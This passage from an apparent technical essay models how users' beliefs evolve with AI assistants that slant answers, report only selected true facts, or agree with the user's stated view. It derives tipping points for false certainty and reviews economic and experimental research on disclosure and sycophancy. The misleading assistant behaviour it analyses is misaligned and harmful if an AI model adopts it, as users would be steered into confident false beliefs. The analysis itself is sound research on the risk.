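An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near-tie behaves like one for a long time. Although the truth fits slightly better at s = 0.15, about 16% of users are at least 99% sure of the falsehood after 1,000 answers, and about 1.7% are after 10,000. Yang and Zhu found the same pattern when they compared two hypotheses for a fair coin, a 0.42 and a 0.6 probability of heads. The worse hypothesis, 0.6, received more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of datasets with 1,000 tosses. They write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable", and suggest that this may explain why biologists so often get near-certain results for evolutionary trees, including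 conflicting trees from the same data. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability goes to one model even though other measures show little difference in fit.

When the tied hypotheses make identical predictions, no answer can favour one over another, so with a finite list their odds stay at their prior values. With a continuum of hypotheses, Jin (2026) proves in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* that belief concentrates on the explanations that need the fewest exact coincidences and whose fit suffers least from small deviations. In one of Jin's examples, a worker tries to explain her stalled career. Either she has no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or she has ability and her circumstances cancel it out exactly. Both explanations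 fit perfectly, but the first requires only one quantity to take an exact value, while the second requires two. After t observations, more of the possibilities close to the first explanation still fit well, so the odds in its favour grow roughly as the square root of t, and she comes to believe that she has no ability.

### Why more answers make the error worse

More answers move the user further from the truth here, even though chance errors average out. At s = 0.3, a short conversation might by luck contain mostly answers that support the true claim, but a long one will almost certainly contain about 58% against it. The user treats that 58% as evidence about the world, so she becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion as she measures it more precisely. If she starts at 50% on the true claim, she is at 3.8% after 50 typical answers and 0.15% after 100.

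A strong prior only delays this. If she starts out 99% sure of the truth, it takes about 144 answers on average for her to become 99% sure of the falsehood.

General caution about the assistant may not help either, because discounting all answers equally slows her down without changing which hypothesis fits best. Suppose she gives every answer half its normal weight. Each one then moves her log odds in the same direction by about 0.2 instead of 0.4, and she again needs about 144 answers to reach false certainty from even odds.

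McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, contrast this growing certainty with the way scientists treat an anomaly. The standard model of cosmology predicts an expansion rate for the universe that conflicts with measurements. More measurements of the same kind do not make cosmologists surer of any version of the model, because no version matches them. A Bayesian who considered only those versions would become more and more sure of the one closest to the measurements.

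### What the best fit is best at

The best-fitting hypothesis is the best of those the user considered, which may all be bad. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives an extreme example. It compares the hypothesis that a success rate has a specific value with the hypothesis that the rate is lower, with all lower values equally likely. If all n trials succeed, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by n + 1 to 1, whatever the specific value is. So 99 successes in a row would favour a success rate of 10% over a lower one by 100 to 1, although a 10% rate is a terrible description of such a run.

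When the assistant is slanted, a hypothesis can also match its answers closely and still be false. At s = 0.3, the naive user ends up expecting 60% of answers to go against the claim, and 58% do, but she is wrong about whether the claim is true.

In Nyberg and colleagues' second example, one wrong assumption leads to another false belief. A clinician thinks that patients like hers survive 6 to 12 months with treatment, and that her prediction software learned from treated patients. The software predicts two months. She could conclude that some of the patients it learned from were untreated, or that the treatment works less well than she thought. If she is certain that all of them were treated, she can only conclude that the treatment works less well. She may then withhold a treatment that would have helped, even if the software's prediction was accurate for the patients it learned from.

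Even when people observe the world directly, the hypothesis that fits best can lead to a worse decision than one that fits less well. Suppose a device works 80% of the time and is worth using if it works more than 70% of the time. Someone who considers only the rates 50% and 99% becomes certain of 50% and stops using the device, because the divergence is 0.193 for 50% and 0.429 for 99%. The 99% hypothesis is closer to the truth in percentage points and would have led to the right choice. It fits worse because it makes failures so improbable that each one counts heavily against it. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the hypothesis with the smallest divergence is often of no interest in itself, though it suits some tasks, such as ordinary linear regression, where it also minimises the average squared error of the predictions.

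Some ways of updating avoid certainty in a single wrong hypothesis. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a learner who moves only part of the way from her current belief to the Bayesian one, and takes smaller steps as observations accumulate. They prove that her predictions converge to those of the best mixture of her hypotheses, which can be much better than the best single one. McLatchie and colleagues designed a different method with the same aim. In the running example at s = 0.3, such a learner would settle at a 10% belief in the claim, because 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 40% = 42%, the share of answers that support it. She would avoid certainty in the falsehood and predict the assistant's answers perfectly, but she would still give the true claim only a 10% chance.

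## Finding the long-run belief when every answer is true but selected

An assistant that says only true things can still mislead a naive user by choosing which ones to tell her. She could check every statement and find no errors. To interpret an answer correctly, she must also account for what the assistant left out.

### How many facts the assistant can choose from

Suppose again that the claim is true and the assistant leans towards "false", but can report only true items. For each answer it has k new items of evidence, each of which supports the claim with probability 0.6. With probability s it looks for an item against the claim and reports one if it has any. Otherwise it picks an item at random.

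When the assistant looks for an item against the claim, it fails only if all k items support the claim, which has probability 0.6^k. Answers against the claim therefore make up a share

$$(1-s)\times 0.4 + s\,(1-0.6^k) = 0.4 + s\,(0.6-0.6^k)$$

of the total. As before, the falsehood becomes the naive user's best-fitting hypothesis once this share passes one half, which happens when

$$s > \frac{0.1}{0.6-0.6^k}.$$

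The table shows this threshold, and what happens if the assistant selects half of its answers in this way.

| Items to choose from | Slant rate above which she becomes certain of the falsehood | Answers against the claim at s = 0.5 | Average number of answers to reach 99% certainty of the falsehood at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 40% | – |
| 2 | 41.7% | 52% | 300 |
| 3 | 26.0% | 59% | 65 |
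| 5 | 19.1% | 66% | 37 |
| 10 | 16.8% | 70% | 30 |
| Invents items freely | 16.7% | 70% | 30 |

With one item, the assistant has nothing to select. With two, its slant changes the answer only if the item it would have picked at random supports the claim and the other does not, which has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. As the number of items k grows, at least one of the others almost certainly goes against the claim. With ten items, the assistant can nearly always find a true statement that affects the user's belief as an invented one would.

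Strong evidence protects the naive user more against selected facts than against invented ones. If each of k items points the right way with probability p, the threshold for s is (p − 0.5)/(p − p^k). For p = 0.9 and six items or fewer, the threshold is above 100%, so even an assistant that slants every answer has too few misleading facts to make the user certain of the falsehood. With seven items it has to slant 95% of its answers, and with twenty items 51%, compared with 44% if it could invent facts. But for p = 0.51, two items are enough to bring the threshold down to 4%.

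Guarding against invention therefore helps most when there are few relevant facts or when most of them point clearly the same way. On a contested question, an assistant that searches the web will usually have far more than ten items to choose from. A rule that it must cite real sources would then leave the user almost as exposed to a slant as before. (True facts can also mislead her when the assistant picks them to match her own view, as Chandra and colleagues found.)

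### What a sceptical user can infer from silence

Selection does less harm to a user who accounts for what the assistant left out. Suppose the assistant has three facts against the claim and two in favour, and lists only the three against. A naive user who started at 50% now gives the claim a probability of 22.9%. Another user, who also started at 50%, knows that the assistant has five facts and lists only those against the claim. She infers that the other two support it and gives the claim 40%, as she would have if she had seen all five.

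In 1981 two economists showed that this kind of scepticism can force a self-interested speaker to reveal everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows how many. The seller may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three", but may not lie.

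A seller with a full box of 100 apples will say so, because buyers would otherwise group the box with those that hold fewer. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most 99, which gives a seller with exactly 99 a reason to speak up. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until buyers take silence as a sign that the box is empty. They likewise take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Economists call this *unravelling*. It happens even when the seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, the case Grossman chose because such a seller has the most reason to mislead.

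Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

This reasoning depends on several conditions that a conversation with an AI assistant often does not meet. If they were met, a rule against false statements would be enough, because users would assume the worst about whatever was missing and a slanted assistant would gain nothing by leaving facts out.

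The buyer knows what the seller could have disclosed, because an apple box has either one number on its label or none. A user who asks about vaccines doesn't know how many relevant studies the assistant has found. In the example with three facts against the claim, suppose the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to have three facts in total or five. She should then give the claim a probability of about 34%. This is a sensible compromise between the two cases, but if there are five facts, the omission still leaves her below the 40% that all five justify.

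The buyer can also verify what the seller discloses. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's statement that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. A user can often check a fact by following a citation, but she can't easily check a summary such as "most of the evidence points the other way", and no citation can show her that a list is complete.

Disclosure must also take almost no time or effort. Grossman excludes cases such as a doctor explaining a contribution to the study of ulcers, because the listener might need four years of medical training to follow it. An assistant's answer has to be short enough to read, so even an impartial assistant leaves out most of what it could say. An omission is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is hiding something.

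Buyers know that a seller wants a high price, so they know in which direction to be sceptical. But a user who suspects her assistant of a slant may not know which side it favours. If she considers both directions equally likely, a missing fact could have supported either side.

Finally, unravelling requires the seller to react to the buyers' scepticism. An assistant whose training has fixed its selection rule may keep omitting the same facts no matter how sceptical its users become, though a user who knows the rule can still correct for it, as in the example with five facts.

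### When there may be nothing to disclose

Dye (1985) showed that unravelling stops partway if the sender may have no information. In Grossman's apple example, suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, that buyers pay in proportion to the number they expect, and that they think there is a 50% chance the seller never counted. A silent seller may now simply have nothing to report. The boxes of sellers who never counted hold 50 apples on average, which raises the price of a silent seller's box.

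A seller who has counted will stay silent if the number is below what buyers expect from a silent seller. That expectation must be accurate given who actually stays silent, which puts it at about 41 apples. Sellers who have counted fewer than 41 therefore stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them from sellers who never counted. The cut-off falls to 24 if buyers are 90% sure that the seller has counted, and to zero only if they are certain.

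A user can never be sure that an assistant has found all the relevant evidence. If the assistant mentions no study supporting a claim, there may be no such study, or the assistant may have failed to find one, or it may have found one and left it out. A user who can't tell these cases apart has to average over them, so a slanted assistant can omit evidence without the user being sure that it did.

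A user can also be too suspicious. Suppose she is certain that her assistant chooses each answer from two items of evidence and always picks one against the claim if it can. She expects 36% of its answers to support the claim if it is true and 16% if it is false. In fact the assistant is impartial and the claim is false, so 40% of the answers support it. That rate is much closer to 36% than to 16%, so she becomes certain that the false claim is true, after about 30 answers on average. She gives each supporting answer too much weight because she thinks the assistant offered it only when it had no evidence against the claim.

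Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, examines a related danger among people who make the same decision one after another. Each has some private information and sees some of the earlier decisions. A shopping site, for instance, may show purchases more often than decisions not to buy. People who know how likely each kind of decision is to appear can correct for the selection and learn from gaps in the record. If the site shows every purchase and no decisions not to buy, a gap means someone chose not to buy. Zhao proves that, under fairly general conditions, people who know these probabilities eventually make the right choice.

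Zhao also proves that an arbitrarily small error about the display probabilities can prevent this. In the proof, people are sure that a particular decision always appears, when it is occasionally missing. Some of them go on choosing wrongly however long the sequence becomes, because they take each gap as conclusive evidence that the person chose the opposite. Zhao doesn't claim that every small error has this effect. In the running example, a slightly wrong estimate of the slant rate does no lasting harm as long as the user's two hypotheses predict clearly different shares of supporting answers.

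### Whether people correct for what they don't see

Unravelling also requires people to be as sceptical of silence as the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acted. Unravelling failed because senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average they expected correctly.

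Jin and colleagues' receivers had to guess how senders would behave, but Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, told participants the selection rule. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant first saw one of the six numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

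In one task, for example, the first number was 150, and a participant who guessed "above 100" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate is 110. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, so they had the same information without having to infer it. Their average estimate was 109.8. Participants who had to make the inference gave an average estimate of 119.4, almost halfway from the right answer to the visible average.

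Enke measured this on a scale from 0, for someone who corrects fully for the hidden numbers, to 1, for someone who averages only the visible ones. Across eight such tasks, the 74 participants who faced selection had an average score of 0.49. This was 0.4 to 0.6 higher than for the 38 people in the control group, depending on the estimation method. The error also lowered participants' expected earnings from their estimates, to €6.33 against €10.32 in the control group.

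In another version, 75 people first did six practice tasks and after each round learned the true averages and what their estimates would have earned. Enke found no sign that this feedback made them neglect the hidden numbers less in the eight tasks that followed. This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that scepticism depends on repeated feedback, but the lesson was easier to learn in their game. A receiver who repeatedly sees what a silent sender was hiding can learn the simple rule that silence means bad news. Enke's participants learned only that their estimate had been too high or too low, which could have been chance, and the direction of the error depended on their first guess. A person asking an assistant about a contested question usually gets neither kind of feedback.

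To explain the neglect, Enke tested whether people knew about the hidden numbers but didn't know how to correct for them. When asked directly what numbers above 100, or below 100, would average, almost 80% answered correctly. Another version of the experiment hid numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for, and people should have counted each hidden number as 100. Many still averaged only the numbers they saw, and the spread of scores was statistically indistinguishable from before. Enke concluded that for many participants the hidden numbers never came to mind.

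Two further tests support this explanation. In one, Enke varied how hard the visible numbers were to average. Correcting for the hidden numbers stayed equally easy, because any hidden number was always 70 for participants who had guessed "above 100". Harder averaging still raised the neglect score by 0.2 to 0.3. In the other, participants' instructions and screens included a one-sentence hint to pay attention also to the draws that the computer did not show. The hint reduced the average score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10, though some people evidently needed more than a reminder.

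These results may understate the problem with an assistant. Enke's participants knew how many numbers there were and which ones the computer would hide, and they had an immediate financial reason to think about what was hidden. A chatbot user knows neither how many facts there are nor how the chatbot selects them. But she may be more wary of a source she suspects of having an agenda than Enke's participants were of a computer following a stated rule.

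Participants also varied widely around the average score of about one half. Of the 53% who applied a stable rule across tasks, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. The other 47% were inconsistent from one task to the next and scored 0.35 on average.

This split affects long-run beliefs. Suppose in the running example that the assistant has three items to choose from and slants half of its answers towards "false". A naive user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood after 65 answers on average, while a user who corrects fully becomes 99% sure of the truth after about 60. If a third user's log odds always moved by the average of their two steps, they would have almost no drift, and her belief would swing back and forth as in a tie. If users resemble Enke's consistent participants, few will update this way, and the same true statements will make some users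 certain that the claim is true and others certain that it is false.

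## Finding the long-run belief when the assistant follows the user's view

Berk's theorem assumes a fixed mix of answers, but the answers of an assistant that agrees with its user depend on what she says, which depends on what she already believes. In the earlier example, an assistant that invented support for her view half the time backed a true claim in 75% of its answers when she was 90% sure of it, but in only 35% when she was 90% sure it was false. The best-fitting hypothesis is "true" for the first mix and "false" for the second, so it changes with her belief. We therefore have to find the beliefs she would keep after seeing the answers those beliefs produce, and then work out which of them she is likely to reach.

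### Beliefs that fit the evidence they produce

The economists Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack studied this problem in a 2018 paper on overconfidence. The 2026 chapter by Esponda and Pouzo gives a simple version. A worker's output is the sum of her ability and effort, multiplied by the return to effort, plus noise. She is certain that her ability is higher than it is, and she tries to learn the return from her output.

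Suppose that her ability is 1 but she is sure it is 2, that the true return is 1, and that her best effort equals whatever she thinks the return is. If she starts at the ideal effort of 1, her output averages (1 + 1) × 1 = 2. She thinks her ability and effort add up to 2 + 1 = 3, so she concludes that the return is only 2/3 and cuts her effort to 2/3. Her output then averages 1.67, which she divides by 2.67 to get a return of 0.625. She cuts her effort again, and both her effort and her estimate of the return eventually settle at about 0.618. At that point, her effort is right for the return she believes in and her average output is exactly what she expects, so she has no reason to reconsider, although she is working almost 40% less than she should.

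Esponda and Pouzo named such a resting point a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* in 2016. It consists of a pattern of behaviour and a belief that satisfy two conditions:

1. The behaviour is the best available, given the belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to the hypotheses that best fit the data which that behaviour produces.

For the second condition, let σ(a) be the share of the time that she takes action a. The best-fitting hypotheses are those that minimise the average divergence over her actions,

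$$\Theta_m(\sigma)=\arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

The only change from Berk's formula is that the data now depend on a. If her behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because once she has settled on one action, the data come from a fixed distribution and Berk's theorem applies.

In a conversation with an assistant, the action is the view the user states. She may not be choosing it to maximise anything, but Esponda and Pouzo point out that their results also cover people who follow some other rule, provided that it responds smoothly enough to their beliefs. Equilibrium requires only that her belief fit the answers she gets to what she says, and she never hears what the assistant would have told her if she had said the opposite.

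### The model of Chandra and colleagues

In the model of Chandra and colleagues, the user says the claim is true with probability equal to her current belief in it, and otherwise says it is false. With probability π, the assistant supports the view she states. The naive user carries her updated belief into the next round, and it affects what she says then. The assistant doesn't need to know whether the claim is true.

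In each round, the assistant supports whichever answer the user gives, "true" or "false", and does not steer her toward a fixed answer.

In the simulations, the claim was true and the user began by thinking it equally likely to be true or false. The researchers counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user was at least 99% sure that the claim was false at any point in the 100 rounds. They set a high threshold because someone that confident might act on her belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

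In ten randomly chosen conversations at π = 0.8, some users quickly become nearly certain of the truth and others of the falsehood. The share of conversations that spiral is already significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1 and rises with π to one half at π = 1. A stronger initial belief in the truth, or a stricter threshold than 99%, lowers all the rates without changing this pattern.

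The figure of one half follows from symmetry. At π = 1 the answers depend only on what the user says, so she is as likely to become certain of one side as of the other. Chandra and colleagues explain that the opinion she states first decides which side, but in the running example this holds for about 74% of users, because a user's second or third statement can still go the other way. Once she has received three more answers for one side than for the other, she stays with that side 97% of the time.

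False statements could cause some of the damage even when they don't please the user. To check this, the researchers simulated an assistant that makes up evidence at random with probability π. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the assistant that follows the user's view, at every π above zero. The difference is larger in the long run. Random inventions are half for and half against the claim, so the share of answers against it is 0.4 + 0.1π. This stays below one half unless every answer is invented, so the user still drifts towards the truth. At π = 0.5, about 9% of users would at some point be 99% sure of the falsehood, and all of them would eventually recover.

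Restricting the sycophantic assistant to true items reduced the number of spirals, but the rate still rose with π and was again significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1. (In further simulations, users who suspected sycophancy spiralled less often, though not never.)

These simulations measure how often users reach 99% within 100 rounds. They do not show whether those users would stay there.

### The tipping point

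For the long run, let q be the probability that the user gives to the falsehood (rather than a share of answers, as before). She says "false" with probability q. If the assistant invents its support, answers in favour of the falsehood make up a share

$$\pi q + 0.4(1-\pi)$$

of the total. The first term is the sycophantic answers in rounds where she says "false". The second is the impartial answers that happen to go against the claim. As before, she drifts towards the falsehood when this share is above one half:

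$$q > 0.4 + \frac{0.1}{\pi}.$$

This is her *tipping belief*. Below it she tends to move towards the truth, and above it towards the falsehood. The tipping belief is below 100% only if the rate of sycophancy, π, is greater than 1/6. At a lower rate, even a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood hears more answers against it than for it, so she drifts back towards the truth. Above 1/6, false certainty is stable, meaning that a user who comes close to it has a positive chance of never leaving.

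The threshold is the same as for an assistant that is slanted towards "false", because a user who is sure of the falsehood always says "false". An assistant that always agrees with her then behaves just like one that favours "false" whatever she says. A slant above 1/6 leads every user to the falsehood, but with a sycophantic assistant the truth is also stable, because when q is close to zero, the share of answers supporting the falsehood is about 0.4(1 − π), which is less than one half for every π.

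Users who are already close to the truth approach it faster when the assistant is sycophantic. At π = 0.5, a user who is nearly sure of the true claim hears support for it in 80% of answers, and her belief moves toward it three times as fast as it would with an impartial assistant. People who talked only to these users might conclude that the assistant was helping them learn.

If the assistant can report only true items and has two to choose from, it supports the falsehood in 64% of its sycophantic answers when she says "false" and in 16% when she says "true". The total share is

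$$0.4 - 0.24\pi + 0.48\pi q,$$

which passes one half when q > 0.5 + 5/(24π). False certainty is then stable only if π is greater than 5/12, or about 42%.

The probability of ending up on each side also follows from these shares. Let n be the number of answers against the claim minus the number for it, so that the belief in the falsehood is q = 1.5ⁿ/(1 + 1.5ⁿ). Let uₙ be the share of answers against the claim at that belief. The chance hₙ that she ends up certain of the falsehood must equal its average after one more answer,

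$$h_n = u_n h_{n+1} + (1-u_n)h_{n-1},$$

with hₙ going to 0 as n falls and to 1 as n rises. Solving for a user who starts at n = 0 gives the table. Its percentages are for conversations of unlimited length.

| π | Inventing: tipping belief | Inventing: ever 99% sure of the falsehood | Inventing: end up certain of it | True items only: tipping belief | True items only: ever 99% sure of the falsehood | True items only: end up certain of it |
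|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.8% | 0% | None | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0.1 | None | 3.3% | 0% | None | 1.3% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9.3% | 5.2% | None | 2.1% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 17% | 17% | None | 3.2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% | 31% | 92% | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 71% | 15% | 15% |

At π = 0.1, the higher spiral rate that Chandra and colleagues found therefore comes entirely from users who cross the 99% threshold temporarily. About 1 user in 30 becomes 99% sure of the falsehood at some point, compared with 1 in 130 with an impartial assistant, and all of them would return to the truth if they kept asking. But they would need about 135 more answers on average just to get back to even odds. A simulated conversation lasts only 100 rounds, so the belief would look permanent to the user and to anyone who watched for that long.

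Where both beliefs are stable, chance variation in the first few answers strongly affects which one the user reaches. Suppose π = 0.5 and the assistant invents its support. If the first three answers all go against the claim, as happens to about one user in eight, the user has a 78% chance of ending up certain of the falsehood. If the first three all support the claim, that chance is under 4%. With an impartial assistant, the first three answers would not affect the user's final belief.

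### Which equilibria can last

The running example has up to three Berk–Nash equilibria. In one, the user is certain of the truth and always says "true". In another, which exists when π is at least 1/6, she is certain of the falsehood and always says "false". The third is the tipping belief. A user who holds it says "false" just often enough that half the answers support each side, so both hypotheses fit equally well and the equilibrium condition allows any belief, including hers. But an equilibrium belief does not always last. The next answer moves her off the tipping belief, and the drift then carries her further away.

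*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) gives a stricter test. If several hypotheses fit the data equally well, an action can be a long-run outcome only if it is optimal whichever of them the person comes to believe. The paper calls an equilibrium that passes this test *uniform*. In one example, a monopolist can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers value the product at between 3 and 7, but she thinks the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. The only equilibrium price is 5, where both ranges predict sales equally well, but 5 is the best price only if she believes in the higher range. Sooner or later a run of poor sales convinces her of the lower range and she cuts the price, so she never settles on one price.

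Fudenberg and colleagues' results on persistence apply closely to a naive user. They study people with *causation neglect*, who think that their actions have no effect on what they observe. In one example, a seller chooses between low and high output, and her competitor responds by producing a lot two-thirds of the time if she produces little, and one-third of the time if she produces a lot. High output is the better choice. But a seller who thinks that her competitor ignores her can get stuck at low output, because she expects the competitor's high production to continue whatever she does.

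The researchers prove that such people have a positive chance of settling into any equilibrium whose action is strictly best under all the best-fitting hypotheses, whatever their initial beliefs, as long as they rule out none of their hypotheses. A naive user makes the same mistake about her own words. If π is above 1/6, she could end up certain of the falsehood unless she starts out certain of the truth, although the risk falls quickly as her initial confidence in the truth rises. At π = 0.5, a user who starts out 88% sure of the true claim has about a 1 in 220 chance of this happening.

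Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, work with beliefs directly and leave the person's motives out. Certainty in a hypothesis is *locally stable* if people who start close enough to it converge to it with a probability as near to 1 as one likes. It is *globally stable* if they converge to it from every starting belief that rules nothing out. Their main results give conditions that are easy to check here:

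- If a belief is not a Berk–Nash equilibrium, people who come near it will leave again.
- If a hypothesis strictly fits best when people are certain of it, that certainty is locally stable.
- If one hypothesis fits worse than another at every belief, it can be struck out, and the comparison repeated among those that remain. If only one hypothesis survives, certainty in it is globally stable. (This result requires the answers to vary continuously with belief, as they do here.)

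When π is below 1/6, the truth fits better than the falsehood at every belief, so it is globally stable. When π is above 1/6, certainty in the truth and certainty in the falsehood are both locally stable, so neither is globally stable.

The proof adapts a convergence argument that fails when the user's model is misspecified. With an impartial assistant and a true claim, the user's odds on the falsehood are multiplied by 1.5 with probability 0.4 and divided by 1.5 with probability 0.6. The average factor is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6/1.5 = 1. Odds that do not grow on average, and cannot be negative, must converge. At π = 0.1, however, a user who is nearly sure of the falsehood hears support for it 46% of the time, and the average factor becomes 1.05. Her odds now grow on average, even though her log odds fall on average. Frick and colleagues therefore use a power of the odds. The cube root, for example,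 is multiplied by about 0.998 on average in this case, and by less at every other belief. It must therefore converge, and so must the odds.

The closest formal match to Chandra and colleagues' user comes from research on algorithms. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study *Thompson sampling*, a method in which a program picks a hypothesis at random according to its current belief and acts as if that hypothesis were true. The simulated user chooses what to say in the same way. When there are two hypotheses that recommend different actions, the long-run result depends on which hypothesis fits better after each action:

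| Which hypothesis fits better | Long-run belief | Assistant in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| The same one after either action | Certainty in that hypothesis | Agrees with the user, π below 1/6 |
| The one she has just acted on | Certainty in either, decided by early chance | Agrees with the user, π above 1/6 |
| The one she has not acted on | Never settles | Contradicts the user, π above 1/6 |

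The last row describes an assistant that argues against whatever the user says. Suppose it invents evidence against her stated view half the time and is otherwise impartial. When she is sure of either the truth or the falsehood, she then hears mostly support for the other. Her belief in the falsehood is therefore pulled back towards 40%, and stays between 10% and 90% about 95% of the time. An assistant that contradicted the user instead of agreeing with her would prevent false certainty, but she would never find out whether the claim was true.

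### What can move the tipping point

The long-run belief also depends on how the user chooses which view to state. Chandra and colleagues' user sometimes states the view she thinks less likely, which gives the assistant an occasion to support that view. A user who always states the view she thinks more likely never does this, so her tipping belief is 50% for every π above 1/6. She also has a higher chance of ending up certain of the falsehood, at 9.5% instead of 5.2% when π = 0.2, and 38% instead of 31% when π = 0.5.

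Her past statements also have a lasting effect. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that after many rounds a person's belief depends mainly on how often she has taken each action. They use a generalised differential equation to describe how this frequency changes. In the running example, the falsehood fits the whole record of answers better if she has said "false" in a share of rounds above 0.4 + 0.1/π, which is the same expression as the tipping belief.

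Suppose that at π = 0.5 a user has said "false" 100 times and heard the typical 70 answers against the claim and 30 for it. She then decides to argue for the claim, whatever she privately thinks. Now 80% of the answers support it, and after about 67 more rounds she is back at even odds. By then she has said "false" in 100 out of 167 rounds, or 60%. Arguing the other side can thus undo a false belief, but it would undo a true one in the same way.

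If she also reads one honest item from another source for every answer she gets, the value of π above which false certainty is stable rises from 1/6 to 1/3. With five honest items per answer, false certainty is not stable at any π.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the user is Bayesian. In their equation for the user's log odds, one force pulls her back to her usual view and another pushes her further in the direction she already leans. The strength of the push, a, is the product of how much the assistant echoes her and how much she likes flattery. If she is equally prone to both views, at a rate r, two stable beliefs appear once a exceeds 2r. Strong enough outside evidence can then move her from one to the other.

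The two models differ in how extreme those beliefs are. In the equation of Ghosh and colleagues, a user whose a is twice the threshold settles at about 90% confidence, because the pull back towards her usual view grows faster than the push away from it. A Bayesian has no usual view to return to and keeps counting every answer, so she approaches certainty. Both models have a tipping point, which is some evidence that the tipping point does not depend on perfect reasoning, but Ghosh and colleagues chose their equation for its shape and did not fit it to data on real users.

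A fixed π may also be too simple. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a model by Gallacher in which the assistant becomes more sycophantic when the user is satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. This is dangerous because a higher π lowers the tipping belief. At π = 0.2, the tipping belief is 90%, so a user who is 75% sure of the falsehood drifts towards the truth. If π rises to 0.5, the tipping belief falls to 60%, and the same user, still 75% sure, drifts towards the falsehood.

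As with a slanted assistant, the threshold falls towards zero as the honest answers become less informative. This matters if people ask less probing questions as they grow more confident. Frick and colleagues study a person who puts less effort into getting feedback on her ability as she becomes more certain, and who reads that feedback slightly too favourably. Her error stays the same size as the feedback becomes less informative, so it eventually outweighs the feedback. She ends up certain that her ability is as high as she can imagine, whatever it really is. A user who sought weaker evidence as she became more certain could likewise be misled by an assistant with a very low π.

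### Why the average belief stays put while individuals become certain

Batista and Griffiths prove that their milder kind of sycophantic assistant, which generates evidence as though the user were right, leaves her belief unchanged on average. Let p(h) be the probability she gives to hypothesis h. She picks a hypothesis h* to state according to these probabilities, the assistant draws evidence d from p(d | h*), and she updates as if d came from the world. Her expected new belief in h is

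$$\sum_d \underbrace{\frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'}p(d\mid h')\,p(h')}}_{\text{her belief after hearing }d}\;\underbrace{\sum_{h^*}p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*)}_{\text{chance of hearing }d} \;=\; \sum_d p(d\mid h)\,p(h) \;=\; p(h).$$

The chance of hearing d equals the denominator of Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. This means she hears each piece of evidence as often as she expects to, and nobody can expect her own belief to move in a particular direction.

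Suppose she is 70% sure of the claim. She hears support for it with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. After a supporting answer she is 77.8% sure, and after an opposing one 60.9%. The average is 0.54 × 77.8% + 0.46 × 60.9% = 70%, regardless of whether the claim is true. The same holds after every round, so the average belief of a large group of such users would be no closer to the truth after a thousand answers than at the start.

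Each individual nevertheless becomes certain. Batista and Griffiths argue that if the evidence keeps coming from h*, her belief concentrates on h*, just as it would concentrate on the truth if the evidence came from the world. That argument treats h* as fixed, but in their model she picks a new hypothesis to state in every round. The conclusion still holds. Each answer is drawn from her current predictions, and because she updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probabilities she gives to successive answers yields the probability of the whole sequence averaged over her *initial* beliefs. The answers are therefore distributed exactly as if somebody had picked one hypothesis at the start, with her initial probabilities, and drawn all the evidence from it.

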